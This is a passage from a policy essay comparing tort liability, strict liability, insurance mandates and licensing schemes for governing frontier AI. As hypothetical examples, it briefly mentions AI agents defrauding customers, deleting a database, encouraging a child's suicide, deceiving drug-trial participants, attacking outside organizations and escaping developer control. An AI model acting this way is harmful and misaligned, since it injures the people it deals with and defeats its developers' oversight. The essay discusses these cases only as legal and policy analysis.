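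Negligence law compensates lost money or distress alone only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may therefore have nobody to sue, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem." In an American court, the publisher that lost €40,000 of sales when an agent deleted the bookshop's database would probably have the same problem. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges extend the duty of care to AI behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would help the defrauded customer but not the publisher, because deleting a database by mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on what people can legitimately expect of a safe model, which might help both.

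The other weakness is the cost of proving carelessness. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family may have to pay experts to work out what the developer did wrong in training. Ramakrishnan thinks the chatbot's behavior alone should be enough to get the case to a jury.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers of frontier AI should have to pay for the injuries that result from their work, however careful they were. The law already applies this rule, called strict liability, to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Strict liability gives developers a financial reason to invent better precautions instead of stopping at the well-established ones that satisfy negligence law.

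A company can't pay more than it has, so Weil would make it pay for a catastrophe that nearly happened, while it still can. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

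Each participant would then receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter.

The proposal is ingenious, but the award is large enough to deter only if the developer is certain to be sued. If the developer saw a one-in-ten chance of a visible near miss, its expected payment would be $200 million, and the award would have to rise to $20 billion to have the intended effect. Weil accepts that the method works badly if near misses are unlikely. American courts also generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation.

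Weil would therefore also require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model without either an insurer or enough capital of its own. This might work, but it would give insurance companies much the same power over AI that the FDA has over drugs, so it would not really avoid approval regulation.

Some harms have no suitable defendant. In another of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its rushed system injures someone. It isn't plausible to hold Meta liable for that injury, though its decision to publish the model contributed to it.

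Liability can also discourage safety research. A developer that tests its model for deception and finds some has produced evidence for future plaintiffs, which it could have avoided by not testing. Since everyone else depends on developers to discover such dangers, Ramakrishnan, although a defender of negligence law, calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed. According to Weil, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an earlier article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), treated tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived.

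Weil replies that a regulator has to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less information. That is true, but the jury has more information because an accident has already happened, and the worst accidents may leave no court able to hold a trial.

### Laws against harms that have not happened

Kaminski observes that risk regulation deals with harms that have not happened yet, so it can restrict people to prevent harms that would never have occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. The final law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation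 of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They also think that restricting AI models gains only a few months, because open models soon catch up. They would rather use that time to build "resilience," for example by fixing hospitals' software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

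These are good arguments against banning the release of models, but much weaker ones against requiring developers to monitor their internal agents. That requirement would be rather ordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's own criteria, because agents have already attacked outside organizations, the burden would fall on the company running the agents, and a legislature could pass the rule in the usual way. Resilience also needs new laws and money, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has been poor at providing either.

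ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025) disputes the popular argument that Congress should regulate AI early because it regulated social media too late. People still disagree about whether platforms should remove more content or less, so it is unclear what an earlier law should have required. Congress has failed for years to pass a privacy law that nearly everyone claims to want. Laws can also backfire, as when a measure against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. ITIF adds that nobody can predict what AI will look like in 20 years, and that regulating it too early could be enormously expensive.

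ITIF is right that hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. But its best example is about speech, where people want opposite things. Hardly anybody wants an AI system to escape its developer's control, so people disagree about how likely an escape is and how much to spend on preventing it.

New rules can also go out of date faster than old ones such as the duty of reasonable care, which has no numerical threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that nearly every frontier law assumed that models improve mainly through larger initial training runs. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved largely through reinforcement learning and by using more computing power on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics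 and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also ask whether a developer should count the computing power used on failed runs or on producing artificial training data. SB 53 deals with part of the problem by counting training after the initial run, but it doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering.

### Ball's exception for the frontier

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later became the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries about bad rules that governments cannot undo. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the danger was getting locked into "some suboptimal dynamic" and creating the world regulators had hoped to avoid. Even so, Ball (2025) tentatively concludes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that existing law, though reasonably well suited to self-driving cars,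 drones and robots, does not suit frontier systems, because anybody can copy software without limit and researchers do not fully understand how the models work.

Under Ball's plan, the government would license several competing private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse, but not from suits over an agent that attacked a stranger on its own initiative.

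The reward is weakest where the public most needs developers to join, because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe gains little from protection against being sued for one. The plan would also remove some of the pressure Weil relies on. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticizes a similar scheme because its private verifiers would need licenses and legal powers while taking money from the companies they check. Stout would focus on access to particular dangerous abilities, perhaps with identity checks like those at banks. That makes sense for a hacking tool sold to strangers, but it wouldn't help with a model used only by its developer's staff.

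Ball's work with Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, is more useful on internal models. They would apply frontier rules to companies rather than models, perhaps once a company's yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it protects its secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. A spending threshold would also cover well-funded start-ups with no revenue, which largely escape SB 53, but not a small firm that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

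Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, after seeing what reasoning models such as o1 could do. That is a sensible way to treat the argument about timing, because the right time to regulate depends partly on what the models can do.

### A borrowed rule or none

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their idea from finance and insurance, where regulators supervise the company because its products change too fast to supervise one by one. Even rules designed for frontier AI are therefore partly borrowed, for good political reasons.

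When a rule follows a familiar model, there are already people who know how to run it. Italy's data protection authority could order a change to ChatGPT in 2023 because it had investigators, legal powers and a statute that courts recognized. New York put its AI office inside a department that had supervised banks for years. Borrowed rules also have existing supporters. Parents' groups and state attorneys general had been fighting social media companies long before chatbots appeared, which helps explain why even bills to override state AI laws make exceptions for children.

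A wholly new regime has none of this, and it may never be enacted. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes how an executive order, a bipartisan House draft and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework appeared in Washington within days of one another in June. Six months later Congress had passed no frontier law. A legislator in that position may be choosing between an imperfect rule based on bank supervision and no rule.

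Which rule the legislator borrows still matters. CSIS recommends borrowing the aviation industry's system for sharing safety information, in which airlines send incident reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, and regulators and other companies see them with the names removed. Although an AI agent is not much like an airplane, the system was built for companies that fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and Ramakrishnan worries that AI developers fear the same things. An AI version would need more than goodwill, because when the US cybersecurity agency set up a voluntary program for sharing threat information, many companies joined but few shared anything useful.

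Settling for a borrowed rule also makes it harder to pass a better one later. Legislators who have just passed an AI law will be in no hurry to pass another, and the companies that have learned to comply with it will defend it. Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996 for message boards, and courts are still deciding whether it covers chatbots.
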